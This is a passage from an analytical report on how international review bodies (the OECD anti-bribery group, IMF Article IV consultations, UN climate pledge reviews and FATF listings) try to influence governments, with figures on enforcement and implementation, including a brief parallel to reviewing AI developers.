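The content of the guidelines also suggests that the working group did not have a large influence. Under them, prosecutors should consider whether bribery harmed identifiable American companies and whether a case would advance national security. Miller & Chevalier notes that other members could call this a breach of Article 5. Prosecutors should not, however, single out companies by nationality, which fits the Convention better. At most, the group may have affected when the pause ended and how officials presented the new policy, but there is little sign that it changed the policy itself.

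### How much enforcement returned

Enforcement resumed at a much lower level. The Justice Department settled two corporate cases in 2025, down from nine the year before, and the money involved fell from $1.1 billion to about $123 million. The department closed around half of its open investigations, and its FCPA unit shrank from 32 prosecutors to 22. The SEC brought no FCPA cases that year and appears to have disbanded its specialist unit. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) argues that the pause, staff cuts and sanctions reversals weakened American enforcement and leadership.

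Cases against individuals fared better. Of at least five trials scheduled when the pause began, the department dropped only one. But in May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, arguing that India was better placed to handle the matter. It also reached a new corporate settlement that summer, with the agricultural company Scoular, and advertised for more FCPA prosecutors. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 October the department announced another guilty plea, from a former aircraft maintenance sales manager. The charges in that case were announced in 2013, so the plea is weak evidence of the department's willingness to open new investigations.

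The United States still criticises other countries over bribery. In July 2026 it decided to impose a 25 percent tariff on imports from Brazil, partly on the grounds that Brazil did too little against corruption. The Working Group can't impose such a penalty, and a government acting alone can choose its targets to suit its trade policy.

If Kaczmarek and Newman are right, other countries should eventually enforce less as the American threat fades. So far there is no clear sign of this. British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a taskforce in March 2025, France settled a case with help from Estonia and Ukraine later that year, and the United Kingdom reached an agreement with the defence company Ultra Electronics in May 2026. However, corporate investigations take years, and many of the cases now ending probably began under the old American policy. The FCPA also remains in force, so companies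 still have to consider what a later administration might do. Sanctions against individuals did fall, but that was before the pause, so it doesn't support the theory.

### Designing Phase 5 without a leader

The group is now planning its next round of reviews. It took written submissions in April and May 2026 and met companies, lawyers, academics and campaigners in Paris in June. Two participants, one of them a former OECD legal director, describe the consultation in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Daniel, 2026). They argue that the whole system had assumed one country would set the pace, and that the United States has since reduced its caseload and its engagement with the group.

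Their main proposal is to base the scrutiny a country receives on its current enforcement, not its reputation. In 2022 the group praised the United States for its leading role, but less than three years later the country had paused enforcement. Giving it a lighter review because of its past prosecutions would have reduced scrutiny just when it was most needed.

The group also relies heavily on statistics that governments supply, and a decline in enforcement takes time to appear in them. Bonucci and Daniel want business groups, lawyers, academics and campaigners to regularly send evidence through named contacts. This would cost little and might protect people who fear retaliation if they report failures themselves. They also want reviewers to look less at legislation, which most members now have, and more at how long investigations take and what they achieve.

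Under another proposal, each country would set enforcement goals for the next cycle, adding an element of pledge and review. Bonucci and Daniel warn that such promises are easy to make and hard to test, so they should supplement rather than replace the examination of past conduct. Participants were also wary of country comparisons that people would read as league tables, which governments resist and can game.

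None of these changes would give a government a new reason to prosecute its own exporters. Bonucci and Daniel hope to persuade governments that enforcement protects honest companies from competitors that bribe to win contracts. But they acknowledge that the United States cited competitiveness to justify enforcing less. A single country can gain by exempting its own companies, as in the power station example, and the argument against doing so works only while that country expects others to enforce too.

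Tight budgets will limit what the group can do, and several members complain of overlapping reviews. The group also has to work out how countries should divide penalties and recognise one another's settlements when no single authority coordinates a case, as the United States often has. In August 2026 Bonucci and Daniel expected the group to settle the design over the following months. The group next meets on 8–11 December.

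## IMF Article IV consultations and large economies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the economic policies of nearly all its 191 members, usually once a year. Unlike the OECD group or the UN committees, it also lends money to governments in trouble, so some of the countries it reviews can't easily ignore its advice, though the United States, China and Germany can. For about a decade, Germany resisted IMF advice to spend more, and it finally changed its policy mainly because of fears about its defence.

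### From the visit to the published report

The reviews are named after Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty, which obliges members to supply economic information and to consult the IMF when it asks, but not to follow its advice. Charles Collyns, who has worked for both the IMF and the US Treasury, writes in OMFIF's *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?* (2026) that IMF staff first used the reports to check whether members were meeting their obligations under a system of fixed exchange rates. After that system broke down in the early 1970s, the IMF began to assess each economy more broadly and to recommend policies. Since 2012 its rules have also required staff to examine spillovers, the effects of one country's policies on others.

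A consultation begins when a team of IMF economists visits the country, typically for about two weeks, and talks in confidence with the finance ministry and the central bank. At the end of the visit, the team gives the government a concluding statement with its main findings. It then writes a longer staff report, which other IMF departments check before it goes to the Executive Board. The Board's directors represent the member countries, so the government under review is represented when the Board discusses the report.

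The IMF publishes the report only if the government consents. Georgia's government did so in 2026, according to GBC, a Georgian news outlet. A government can also ask the IMF to delete market-sensitive passages, such as a warning that might start a run on a bank.

A member that delays its consultation risks little. The IMF (2025) publishes a list of countries whose consultations are more than 18 months late. Sometimes the IMF itself causes the delay. The US consultation usually ends in July, but in 2025 the IMF postponed it, hoping the turmoil over President Trump's tariffs would calm down. According to the IMF's calendar, the Board discussed the report on 1 April 2026, about nine months later than usual.

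### Members that borrow and members that never will

In June 2026 the IMF's Board considered Barbados's consultation together with its request for a loan. The IMF normally pays its loans in instalments and can hold back the next one if the government has not met the conditions. A finance minister who needs that money has a strong reason to listen that has little to do with reputation.

Countries that may need to borrow later have a weaker version of the same incentive. A government that has ignored warnings about its debt for five years can expect a harder negotiation when it asks for a loan. Investors may also read the reports before deciding whether to buy its bonds.

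Neither consideration matters much to the United States or Germany. The IMF in turn depends on its largest members, whose votes and support it needs to finance its lending and set the rules for it. Collyns writes that the IMF's voice has typically been muted in the United States and had little influence there, but that it can make headlines and shift the debate in less powerful countries.

### What the IMF means by traction

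The IMF uses "traction" to mean how far its advice influences a member's policy. In its current review of surveillance (its term for monitoring members), the IMF defines traction more broadly, as "constructive policy dialogue, influence on policymaking, and effective communication" (quoted in Mühleisen 2026, *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*).

Of the things the IMF can count as traction, only influence on policymaking requires a government to change what it does. A finance ministry could hold friendly talks with the IMF every spring, read the report with interest and leave its budget unchanged, and the IMF could still count the talks and the publicity as traction.

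Many staff reports have a table at the back in which IMF economists describe what the government has done about earlier recommendations. These tables are the main written record of the IMF's influence. The economists either gave the advice themselves or replaced those who did, so they have some reason to judge partial progress generously. The tables also do not separate reforms the IMF prompted from those the government had already planned.

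### How much advice governments follow

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025) examines what the IMF told governments about taxes, spending and debt from 2008 to 2023. The office is part of the IMF but independent of its management, and it can see almost all the IMF's internal documents. Its evaluators used large language models to classify staff reports, going back to 1998 for some questions. They also closely read reports on a smaller set of countries, interviewed officials, and surveyed governments and mission chiefs, the IMF economists who lead the country visits.

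According to the tables in the staff reports, governments fully implemented 16 percent of past recommendations, partly implemented 61 percent, and did nothing about nearly a quarter. The share fully implemented is close to the 18 percent that UPR Info found in the Universal Periodic Review, but the methods differ too much for the comparison to mean much.

The combined figure of 77 percent therefore depends heavily on what "partly" means. A government that promises to end fuel subsidies but trims them only slightly each year may make "some progress" three years in a row and still keep most of the subsidy.

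The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also asked officials whether their governments had acted on the advice. Fewer than 60 percent said they had done so at least half of the time. The evaluators treat this as a lower implementation rate, but it is a share of officials, not of recommendations. If every official had answered "half of the time", the figure would be 100 percent even though governments had acted on only half the advice.

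Both figures also combine borrowers with countries that will never borrow. In many low-income countries, the IMF's budget advice was tied to the goals of a loan programme. The totals therefore can't show how much governments do in response to IMF advice when the only pressure comes from the IMF's reputation and their own.

The IMF could get officials to agree with its advice more easily than it could get governments to act on it. Seventy-three percent of officials said they agreed fully or more than half of the time with its medium-term budget advice, which was mostly to reduce deficits, but public debt kept rising. Part of the increase came from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, which no finance minister could have prevented. But 85 percent of mission chiefs named politics as the main barrier to governments following their advice, and a finance minister who agrees with the IMF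 still has to get a budget through parliament.

### Different advice for richer and poorer countries

The IMF's advice was not equally thorough everywhere. The evaluators compared advanced economies with two other groups, emerging and middle-income economies and low-income countries.

| | Advanced | Emerging and middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far short-term budget advice responded to a weak economy | Most | Less | Hardly at all |
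| Estimates of what the advice would do to the economy | Fairly common | Rare | Rare |
| Advice covered only deliberate budget changes, not benefits and taxes that adjust by themselves in a recession | 55% | 72% | 91% |
| Reports discussed how the budget fitted with other economic policies | Nearly all | 70% | About half |

The last two rows come from the smaller set of countries that the evaluators studied closely.

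In 2009 the IMF was urging governments in general to support their economies through the financial crisis. Yet in 40 to 60 percent of its reports that year on the two poorer groups of countries, it recommended tightening the budget. Between 2010 and 2019 the share was 70 to 80 percent.

Some of this difference is reasonable. A poor country that can't borrow cheaply may be unable to spend its way out of a recession, and its statistics may be too thin for a good estimate of what spending would achieve. But in about half of the countries the evaluators studied closely, recent reports gave little or no reason for the direction and size of the short-term budget change they recommended, which made it hard for governments to tell caution from bias. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, reads the findings more harshly in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance*.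 It argues that advanced economies receive a proper discussion of trade-offs while poorer countries are mostly told to cut.

The evaluators also found that a mission chief's educational background significantly affected whether the IMF recommended looser or tighter budgets, even after allowing for economic conditions. This suggests that the economics independent experts learned at university influences their advice.

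### Germany's surplus

For years, Germany earned far more from the rest of the world than it spent there. Other countries had to match this current account surplus with deficits. If the German government had invested more at home, for example in railways, Germans would have bought more imports and the surplus would probably have shrunk.

The IMF at first supported the rule that later became an obstacle, the "debt brake" that Germany wrote into its constitution in 2009 to strictly limit federal borrowing. It did so although outside economists warned that the rule left too little room to respond to a recession or to make worthwhile investments. The evaluators say the IMF was slow to see these flaws and late to call for reform.

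From about 2014 the IMF did recommend that Germany spend more, citing weak demand, gaps in infrastructure and the surplus. In its 2016 report, it called for a budget expansion partly to reduce the surplus. By 2022 and 2023 its economists were focusing instead on practical obstacles, such as slow planning approvals and a shortage of municipal staff to manage projects. Germany suspended the debt brake during the pandemic, as the rule allowed in emergencies, and then reinstated it.

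In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake and create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had defended the brake in the election campaign weeks earlier. The main change since then was in Germany's view of its security, after President Trump cast doubt on American support for Ukraine and for Europe's defence.

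The infrastructure fund resembles what the IMF had recommended, and the IMF's analysis may have helped make such a fund respectable. But German economists had also been arguing for reform, and the IMF had made its case for about a decade without getting this result. The IMF had not been asking for the defence exemption, which came first in the politicians' reasoning. At most, it seems fair to say that the IMF's advice was available when a crisis made it useful, as OECD bribery recommendations sometimes are after a scandal.

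Surplus countries may also have felt less pressure from the start. Across all the reports, the evaluators found that the IMF was more likely to tell countries with current account deficits to tighten their budgets, but only somewhat more likely to tell countries with surpluses to loosen theirs.

### How frank the IMF is with its largest members

IMF economists have long known that staff tend to soften their reviews of larger economies. Evaluations in 2011 and 2014, which Mühleisen summarises, documented this tendency. Career incentives favoured conformity over candour, and conclusions drifted towards moderate positions. This can happen without any government complaining, because an economist who expects a dispute over a paragraph can leave it out of the first draft.

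The 2025 evaluation reports a more mixed record. The IMF was outspoken about the American tax cuts of 2017 and Britain's budget plans in 2022, both of which threatened to affect other countries. It was noticeably quieter about the risks of very large spending packages in rich countries during the pandemic.

Two former IMF officials disagree about the latest US review, although they were judging different documents. In March 2026 Collyns called the concluding statement "even more low-key than usual". It criticised the tariffs and the growing public debt, and defended the central bank's independence, which the IMF had not needed to do before, but he thought it should have expressed more alarm about the damage to other countries. Mühleisen, writing in May with the full report available, found it candid. IMF staff had called the US budget path "a growing global stability risk" and projected public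 debt of 140 percent of GDP by 2031.

He complains that hardly anyone heard the findings. None of the specific ones on the United States or China appeared in the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings or in the IMF's flagship forecast. In October the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, did call advanced economies the "worst offenders" on debt, according to ThaiPublica's *IMF จี้ทั่วโลกเร่งซ่อม "ฐานะการคลัง* (2026). The remark was blunt, but it was about a group of countries, so no single finance minister had to answer it.

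China's exchange rate shows why even-handedness is hard to judge. The IMF began publishing an annual report on trade imbalances and currencies more than a decade ago, amid complaints, especially from the United States, that it was too timid about China. OMFIF's *Flawed IMF external policy and exchange rate work* (2025) argued that the IMF was still avoiding tough judgments.

The IMF's next report on China was tougher. Staff estimated that the currency was undervalued by 12 to 21 percent, after adjusting for prices and the currencies of China's trading partners. They used the phrase "external imbalances" more than ten times, according to The Edge Singapore, after not using it at all in 2024. The IMF also put China's 2025 surplus at 3.3 percent of GDP, more than double its earlier projection of 1.5 percent. That change could explain the tougher report, though a Chinese official could suspect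 that the IMF was trying to please Washington.

IMF staff try to guard against such suspicions by using a common method. They assess the 30 largest economies together, give the results as ranges and discuss them with each government, as the IMF explains in its 2026 report on imbalances. This can make the estimates more consistent, but it doesn't determine how the advice is worded. In the Board's 2026 conclusions, as Mühleisen quotes them, China should "scale back unwarranted industrial policy", while the United States should "work constructively with trading partners", which a government can much more easily say it is already doing.

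There is little sign that the tougher language changed Chinese policy. OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026) reports that China appears to have used state-owned banks to slow the rise of its currency in late 2025 and again in 2026.

Leniency towards one member can also weaken the IMF's influence over others. A finance minister in a small country who is told to cut the deficit will notice if the IMF is gentler with the United States about a larger one. Collyns thinks more forthright criticism would have changed US policy little, but that holding back on the United States makes other members doubt the IMF's fairness and analysis.

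### Political influence and the markets

Academics have looked for influence that evaluators inside the IMF might miss. *The Politics of Influence* (Lombardi and Woods, 2008) considers how surveillance might affect governments when the IMF has no loan to withhold. The IMF then has to persuade officials or rely on pressure from other governments, and the countries best placed to apply that pressure often have the most to hide.

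*IMF surveillance and financial markets* (Fratzscher and Reynaud, 2011) examined how borrowing costs in emerging economies moved around the publication of IMF assessments, and found that bond markets reacted more favourably for politically influential countries. Those countries' influence may have won them more lenient assessments, or investors may have expected the IMF to rescue them and so worried less about bad news. Investors may learn something from an IMF report on an emerging economy, but they probably learn less from one on the United States, because thousands of analysts already follow its budget.

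### Does private advice work unseen?

The usual defence of quiet diplomacy is that public reports capture only a small part of what the IMF does. Officials will discuss a weak bank or an unpopular tax more honestly if they know the conversation won't be in the newspapers. Over several years they may come to see the IMF's analysis as their own, and no document will record where it came from. Collyns describes the IMF's wish to be a trusted adviser as conflicting with its wish to be a "ruthless truth teller".

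The defence may well be true of some countries, but it also explains away any lack of visible results. Confidential advice never reaches voters or lenders, so it has to work mainly through learning. Reviewers of AI developers would face the same choice between access and publication, because a company will show an outsider more of its safety testing if none of it will be published.

The evaluators could gather better evidence. They have access to the IMF's internal files, so they could list and date the recommendations that staff made only in private, then ask finance ministries for budget drafts from before and after the visit. If private advice works, the later drafts should be closer to it, and governments that received it should adopt the measures more often than similar governments that did not. These results would be especially strong evidence if they came from countries with no prospect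 of borrowing from the IMF.

Evaluators could use the same files to measure how much reports are softened. They could compare each report's first draft with the version that reached the Board and check whether criticism of large members was removed more often than criticism of small ones. This would miss any criticism that economists never dared to write. Mühleisen suggests regularly surveying staff about whether their messages survive the internal checks.

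### The current surveillance review

The IMF is reconsidering its surveillance in its Comprehensive Surveillance Review, which it carries out every five years. It cancelled a smaller interim review planned for 2025 so that staff could finish the full one by May 2026 (IMF, 2024). The Board's calendar shows no discussion of the full review up to 24 June, so the review missed its May date. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) says the review was due before the October annual meetings in Bangkok and follows criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder.

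Member governments have endorsed candour, rigour and even-handedness in principle. In October 2025 the ministers who guide the IMF supported "tailored and candid advice" (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2025). In April 2026 their chair linked the review to rigour and even-handedness, as the Bretton Woods Project (2026) reports. The Executive Board also backed the evaluators' call for clearer explanations of the trade-offs between long-term spending and debt, according to Business Report (2025).

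Mühleisen proposes requirements that outsiders could check. Every IMF report on a major economy would include a section on harm to other countries, with estimates where possible, and the IMF would have to repeat the findings in its global forecasts and public statements. He argues that this needs no new legal authority. The governments under review would still have to consent, and the largest of them have the most votes at the IMF.

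## Reviews of national climate pledges under the UN climate treaties

Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each country decides how far to limit its greenhouse gas emissions, and the others then look at how well it has reported and what progress it has made. Official reviewers may not tell a government that its pledge is too weak, whereas the IMF can call a government's budget reckless, though it often does so gently. Most governments now take part in the Paris Agreement, so it is the largest example of pledge and review and an obvious model for people who want a similar system for AI. Experiments suggest that review leads people to promise more and that foreign criticism can win over some voters, but so far there is little evidence that review cuts emissions.

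### How two procedures became one

The Paris Agreement was adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, which for years required much more reporting from developed countries than from developing ones. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States insisted that developing countries, and China in particular, open their climate policies to international scrutiny. China and India objected, and the dispute put the talks at risk of failure, according to *Performing accountability* (2021), a study of the reviews that resulted from the dispute.

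In 2010 governments agreed on separate procedures for developed and developing countries. Developed countries went through multilateral assessment, in which experts reviewed a country's report and other governments then questioned it about progress towards its 2020 emissions target. Developing countries went through a gentler process, facilitative sharing of views. Experts "analysed" their reports instead of reviewing them, and the rules excluded questions about whether a country's policies were appropriate.

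The Paris Agreement replaced both with a single process. Every two years, a government submits a transparency report that includes an inventory of its emissions and describes its progress towards its pledge. Developed countries also report the money and technology they provide to poorer ones. A team of technical experts checks the report against the reporting rules, and other governments then question the country in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress".

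| Procedure | Countries | First session | Expert stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral assessment | Developed | 2014 | Technical review |
| Facilitative sharing of views | Developing | 2016 | Lighter technical analysis |
| Facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress | All parties to the Paris Agreement | 2025 | Technical expert review |

### One session, from the first question to the published record

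Julia Gardiner, who chairs the UN body that runs the review sessions, explained how they work in *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026). Three months before a session, an online portal opens where any government can send written questions to the countries under review. Those countries should answer at least a month before the session, or two weeks before if they are developing countries that need longer. They may reply that a question is outside the scope of the review. Each country under review also records a video about its achievements.

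At the session, four or five countries present together. Each speaks for up to five minutes, and then the other governments question the whole group. Each group has about 90 minutes, so each country in a group of five gets about 18 minutes, including its share of the discussion. That is half the time that facilitative sharing of views allowed and less than a tenth of the time in the Universal Periodic Review. Campaigners can watch, but only governments may ask questions. Countries can add written answers afterwards, and the UN publishes the questions, the answers and a recording.

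The third and largest session took place in Bonn in June 2026, with 37 countries under review. The UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026) records 182 written questions, all from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UNFCCC's web page *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* shows that Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uruguay received none. At the session itself, 24 governments asked another 148 questions, an average of four for each country under review. Time ran out before the countries could answer 42 of them.

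China was one of the 37, 17 years after it resisted this kind of scrutiny at Copenhagen.

The questions have also shifted toward what governments do about emissions. *Performing accountability* examined the first four sessions of facilitative sharing of views, in 2016 and 2017, when 35 developing countries took part. Questioners asked mainly about emissions inventories and reporting systems, and less about efforts to cut emissions. In June 2026, around half the questions were about climate policies and pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Part of this change may reflect which countries were under review, since developed countries have fewer problems with their inventories.

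### What "non-punitive" rules out

The detailed rules, which governments agreed in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), require the whole process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. This excludes fines, trade penalties and suspension. The rules also restrict what reviewers may say. Reviewers may point out that a report is incomplete, but they may not judge whether the pledge or the country's policies are adequate. If a developing country says it lacks the capacity to meet a reporting rule, reviewers may not question that.

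An official reviewer who thinks a country's target is too easy cannot say so in the report. Moosmann (2025) points out in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* that Indonesia's 2030 target, for example, is above its current net emissions, and that its own projections suggest it will meet the target. Indonesia can therefore keep its promise while emitting more than it does now. Several other developing countries have set similar targets. There may be good reasons for them, since a growing economy uses more energy.

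The session with other governments ends without recommendations or ratings. Unlike in the Universal Periodic Review, the reviewed government has none to accept, so campaigners have no list to hold it to and nobody can calculate an implementation rate.

The Paris Agreement also has a compliance committee, which describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a government fails to submit a pledge or a required report, but not when a government misses its emissions target. The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, wrote to the governments concerned and offered to consult them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it received 75 new pledges and 13 overdue reports. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) presents these as results of the committee's work. That work probably prompted some of them, but it can't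 explain them all, because the annual climate conference fell in the same months and governments like to arrive with a new pledge.

### Who has reported

The first transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024, and Moosmann counted 86 that arrived in time. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. The other 120 governments had a firm deadline, and 73 met it. China and the United States reported on time, while India sent a report under the older rules. Reports may have been late because governments were short of staff, ministers were slow to approve them, or there was trouble with the UN's reporting software, which was still changing in late 2024.

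Many of the latecomers have since caught up. By July 2026, 105 governments had met all the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not. Earlier, when 110 countries had submitted reports, the submission rate was 70 percent in Eastern Europe and 38 percent in Africa, according to a UNFCCC newsletter on the reviews.

The question sessions are further behind. Three countries took part in the first, nine in the second and 37 in the third. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which negotiators prepared for the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, gives totals of 140 first reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries questioned. A dispute over fossil fuels stopped governments from adopting the draft, but its figures are the latest available. More than half of the agreement's 194 parties have not yet faced questions about their first report, and the second is due on 31 December 2026. The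 first reports mostly contain data up to 2022, so a minister who answers for them in 2027 may be defending a previous government's policies.

### The United States leaves

The United States is no longer reviewed under the Paris Agreement. It joined the agreement in 2016, left in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) recounts that President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. That withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The country will also leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

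The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, no longer takes part in the sessions. It was also one of the three parties that asked the most questions in the early rounds of facilitative sharing of views, along with the European Union and New Zealand.

The US fell behind on its reporting before either withdrawal took effect. It sent its first transparency report in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Environmental Protection Agency then missed the UN's April deadline for its annual emissions inventory, for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration stalls climate pollution report as U.S. emissions progress slows*. A campaign group, the Environmental Defense Fund, obtained the inventory through American freedom of information law, rather than through the treaty, and published it.

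The United States has also been criticized. When the administration announced that it would leave the convention, the UN's climate chief, Stiell, warned that this could only harm American jobs and living standards (*Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, 2026). In October the UN's annual Emissions Gap Report said the American "abandonment" of its pledge had raised the odds of greater warming, according to Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026). Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to Antalya to press for renewed cooperation, but their visit did not change the country's status, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

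Leaving took a year's notice and carried no penalty under the agreement. Still, no other country had followed by April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Does review make governments try harder?

The Paris question sessions are too new for a study of their effect on emissions, so researchers have looked for evidence elsewhere.

*An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes a laboratory game that imitated the agreement. Each group member had some money and could contribute part of it to avert a shared loss. Members first chose a group target, then made non-binding individual pledges, and finally decided how much to give. In some groups, members could also review one another, which raised pledges more than it raised contributions.

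Players in the game can change a pledge without spending any money, so pledges are the easiest thing to change when other people are judging. In an invented example, a group without review pledges $100 and gives $80, while a group with review pledges $140 and gives $90. Review has increased giving by $10, but the share of pledged money that people gave has fallen from 80 to 64 percent. A critic who looked only at broken promises would think review had made matters worse. Governments that expect review might instead learn to pledge little, which they can do under the Paris rules because those rules protect weak pledges from official criticism.

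For *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans. They varied what respondents read about the US record under the Paris Agreement and whether foreign countries had criticised it. The criticism increased respondents' support for complying.

Criticism worked best when the United States had done part of what it promised, and had less effect when the country had done nothing or had complied in full. Criticizing a government that does nothing may change fewer minds because people already disapprove of such a government. A government that had partly complied could weaken the criticism by defending its record. In a real review session, the government can do this before anyone else speaks.

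In the climate experiments, criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Strategic partners carried more weight with governments in the Universal Periodic Review, but most voters probably don't think about arms supplies when they read about climate policy. Political party mattered more, and Democrats were more receptive to the criticism than Republicans, which limits its use against a Republican president.

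The respondents read open condemnation of their country, which UN climate sessions are supposed to avoid. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a newspaper or a foreign minister might achieve with the published reports than of what the sessions themselves achieve.

In *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) asked more than 800 specialists in climate diplomacy and climate science how well naming and shaming would work on their own countries. The specialists expected it to work best in countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious, credible pledges.

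These are expert opinions, not observed changes in policy, and people who trust their government may expect it to respond well to everything. But the answers fit the evidence on human rights treaty bodies, whose reports also seem to depend on campaigners and politicians at home who can use them. The specialists thought shaming would do least where a government has a weak pledge and an indifferent public, which is discouraging because those countries have the most room to improve and matter most to enforcement.

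### Trust and capacity, or a distraction?

Defenders of the climate reviews rarely claim that the reviews shame countries. *Harnessing the Opportunities of the Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2025), by the American climate policy think tank C2ES, describes the sessions as a place to share successes and find help with obstacles. A delegate who has spent years negotiating the wording of climate decisions can ask another country how it paid for its power lines. In June 2026 the organisers added 14 rounds of five-minute conversations.

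The best evidence from defenders of the reviews concerns governments' capacity to track emissions. To write a report, a ministry has to count its country's emissions, which means finding the data and employing people who can use it. The expert reviews then identify what is missing. The first reports and reviews of Andorra, Guyana, Kazakhstan, Panama, South Africa and Türkiye showed similar needs, according to the UNFCCC's newsletter. Seventeen developing countries left emissions projections out of their first reports, as the rules allow, and several told the UN that they would include them next time. If they do, their governments will be better informed, but this will not yet mean that their emissions have fallen.

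It is harder to show that the reviews build trust. In theory, a government will cut emissions more willingly if it can see that others are cutting theirs, so transparency should lead to stronger pledges over time. Yet in November 2024, a decade after multilateral assessment began, the UNFCCC's synthesis of national pledges found "stagnation" in their combined ambition, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Expected warming has fallen since before the Paris Agreement, from more than 4°C to around 2.6°C if governments carry out their plans in full, according to the Antalya draft. But the Paris question sessions began only in 2025, so cheaper renewable energy, which the draft also mentions, is a likelier cause of most of the fall than the reviews.

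Critics think the reporting and review system may draw attention away from the weakness of the pledges. Gupta and van Asselt (2019) argue in *Transparency in multilateral climate politics* that transparency can distract from accountability as well as further it. Governments have spent years negotiating who must report what, and in how much detail, while leaving open the more contentious question of how much each country should do. In *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement*, Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2020) doubt that the new rules will strengthen national pledges. Reviewers are not allowed to call a pledge inadequate, so they put little pressure on a government to improve it.

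*Performing accountability* found some support for the critics in the older sessions. Only 34 countries asked questions, 12 of them developing countries, and participants could neither develop a question into a discussion nor recommend follow-up. Delegates put a good deal of effort into praising the countries under review and the process itself, which the study calls "naming and praising". It warns of ritualism but acknowledges that avoiding the most divisive subjects may have helped build trust. The praise has continued. In the letter, Gardiner invites governments to "understand and commend" one another's progress, and the June 2026 session closed with congratulations to all 37 countries.

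The defenders are probably right about capacity, and the critics about ambition. But people outside the official process can still use the reports to criticize states. Within weeks of the 2024 deadline, Moosmann, who works for a German research institute, had used the reports' tables to show that the United States, the European Union and Japan would need to do more to meet their 2030 targets. A researcher or an opposition politician can also say whether those targets are high enough, which the Paris reviewers could not. This works less well for China. Its main targets concern when emissions peak and how much the economy emits for each unit of output, so outsiders can't compare them directly with the others' targets.

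The second round of reports will allow a better test of the defenders' case. About 80 governments will have answered questions before finishing their second report, while the rest will not have. If review builds capacity, the first group should correct more of the gaps that experts found in their earlier reports. Researchers would have to account for the fact that many countries in this group were also among the first to report, and may have been more capable from the start.

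## Country ratings and blacklists that carry financial costs

The rules of the UN climate reviews don't allow punishment, but some other ratings can cost a country money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) names countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks may then treat customers there with more suspicion. The United States grades other governments on how they fight human trafficking, and a government with a low grade can lose American aid. Governments seem to pass laws faster after a bad rating from either. It is less clear that money is the reason, since the United States has rarely cut aid over a grade and researchers disagree about how much capital a country loses when FATF lists it.

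### How a country gets onto the FATF list

The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. Under its standards, which are not legally binding, governments should, for example, make financing terrorism a crime and require banks to check who their customers are. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how FATF evaluates a country. About five experts in law, finance and policing visit for roughly ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the experts' report and decide its final wording.

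According to a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse at the UCLA Burkle Center, a country with a certain number of failing ratings automatically becomes a candidate for listing and gets some time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on the "grey list" and publishes what it must fix to get off. The grey list had 22 names in June 2026, including Haiti, Yemen, Kuwait, Monaco and Bulgaria, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

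FATF also has a "black list" for the worst cases, published as *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*. FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with listed countries and, in the most serious cases, to take counter-measures. Morse said that only Iran and North Korea have really faced counter-measures.

### What banks do with the grey list

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, but national regulators can still tell firms to pay attention to the list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), encouraged firms to include the list in their risk assessments. Banks also have their own reasons to be careful. According to Morse, regulators fined them close to $2 billion in 2021 for failures in their anti-money-laundering controls.

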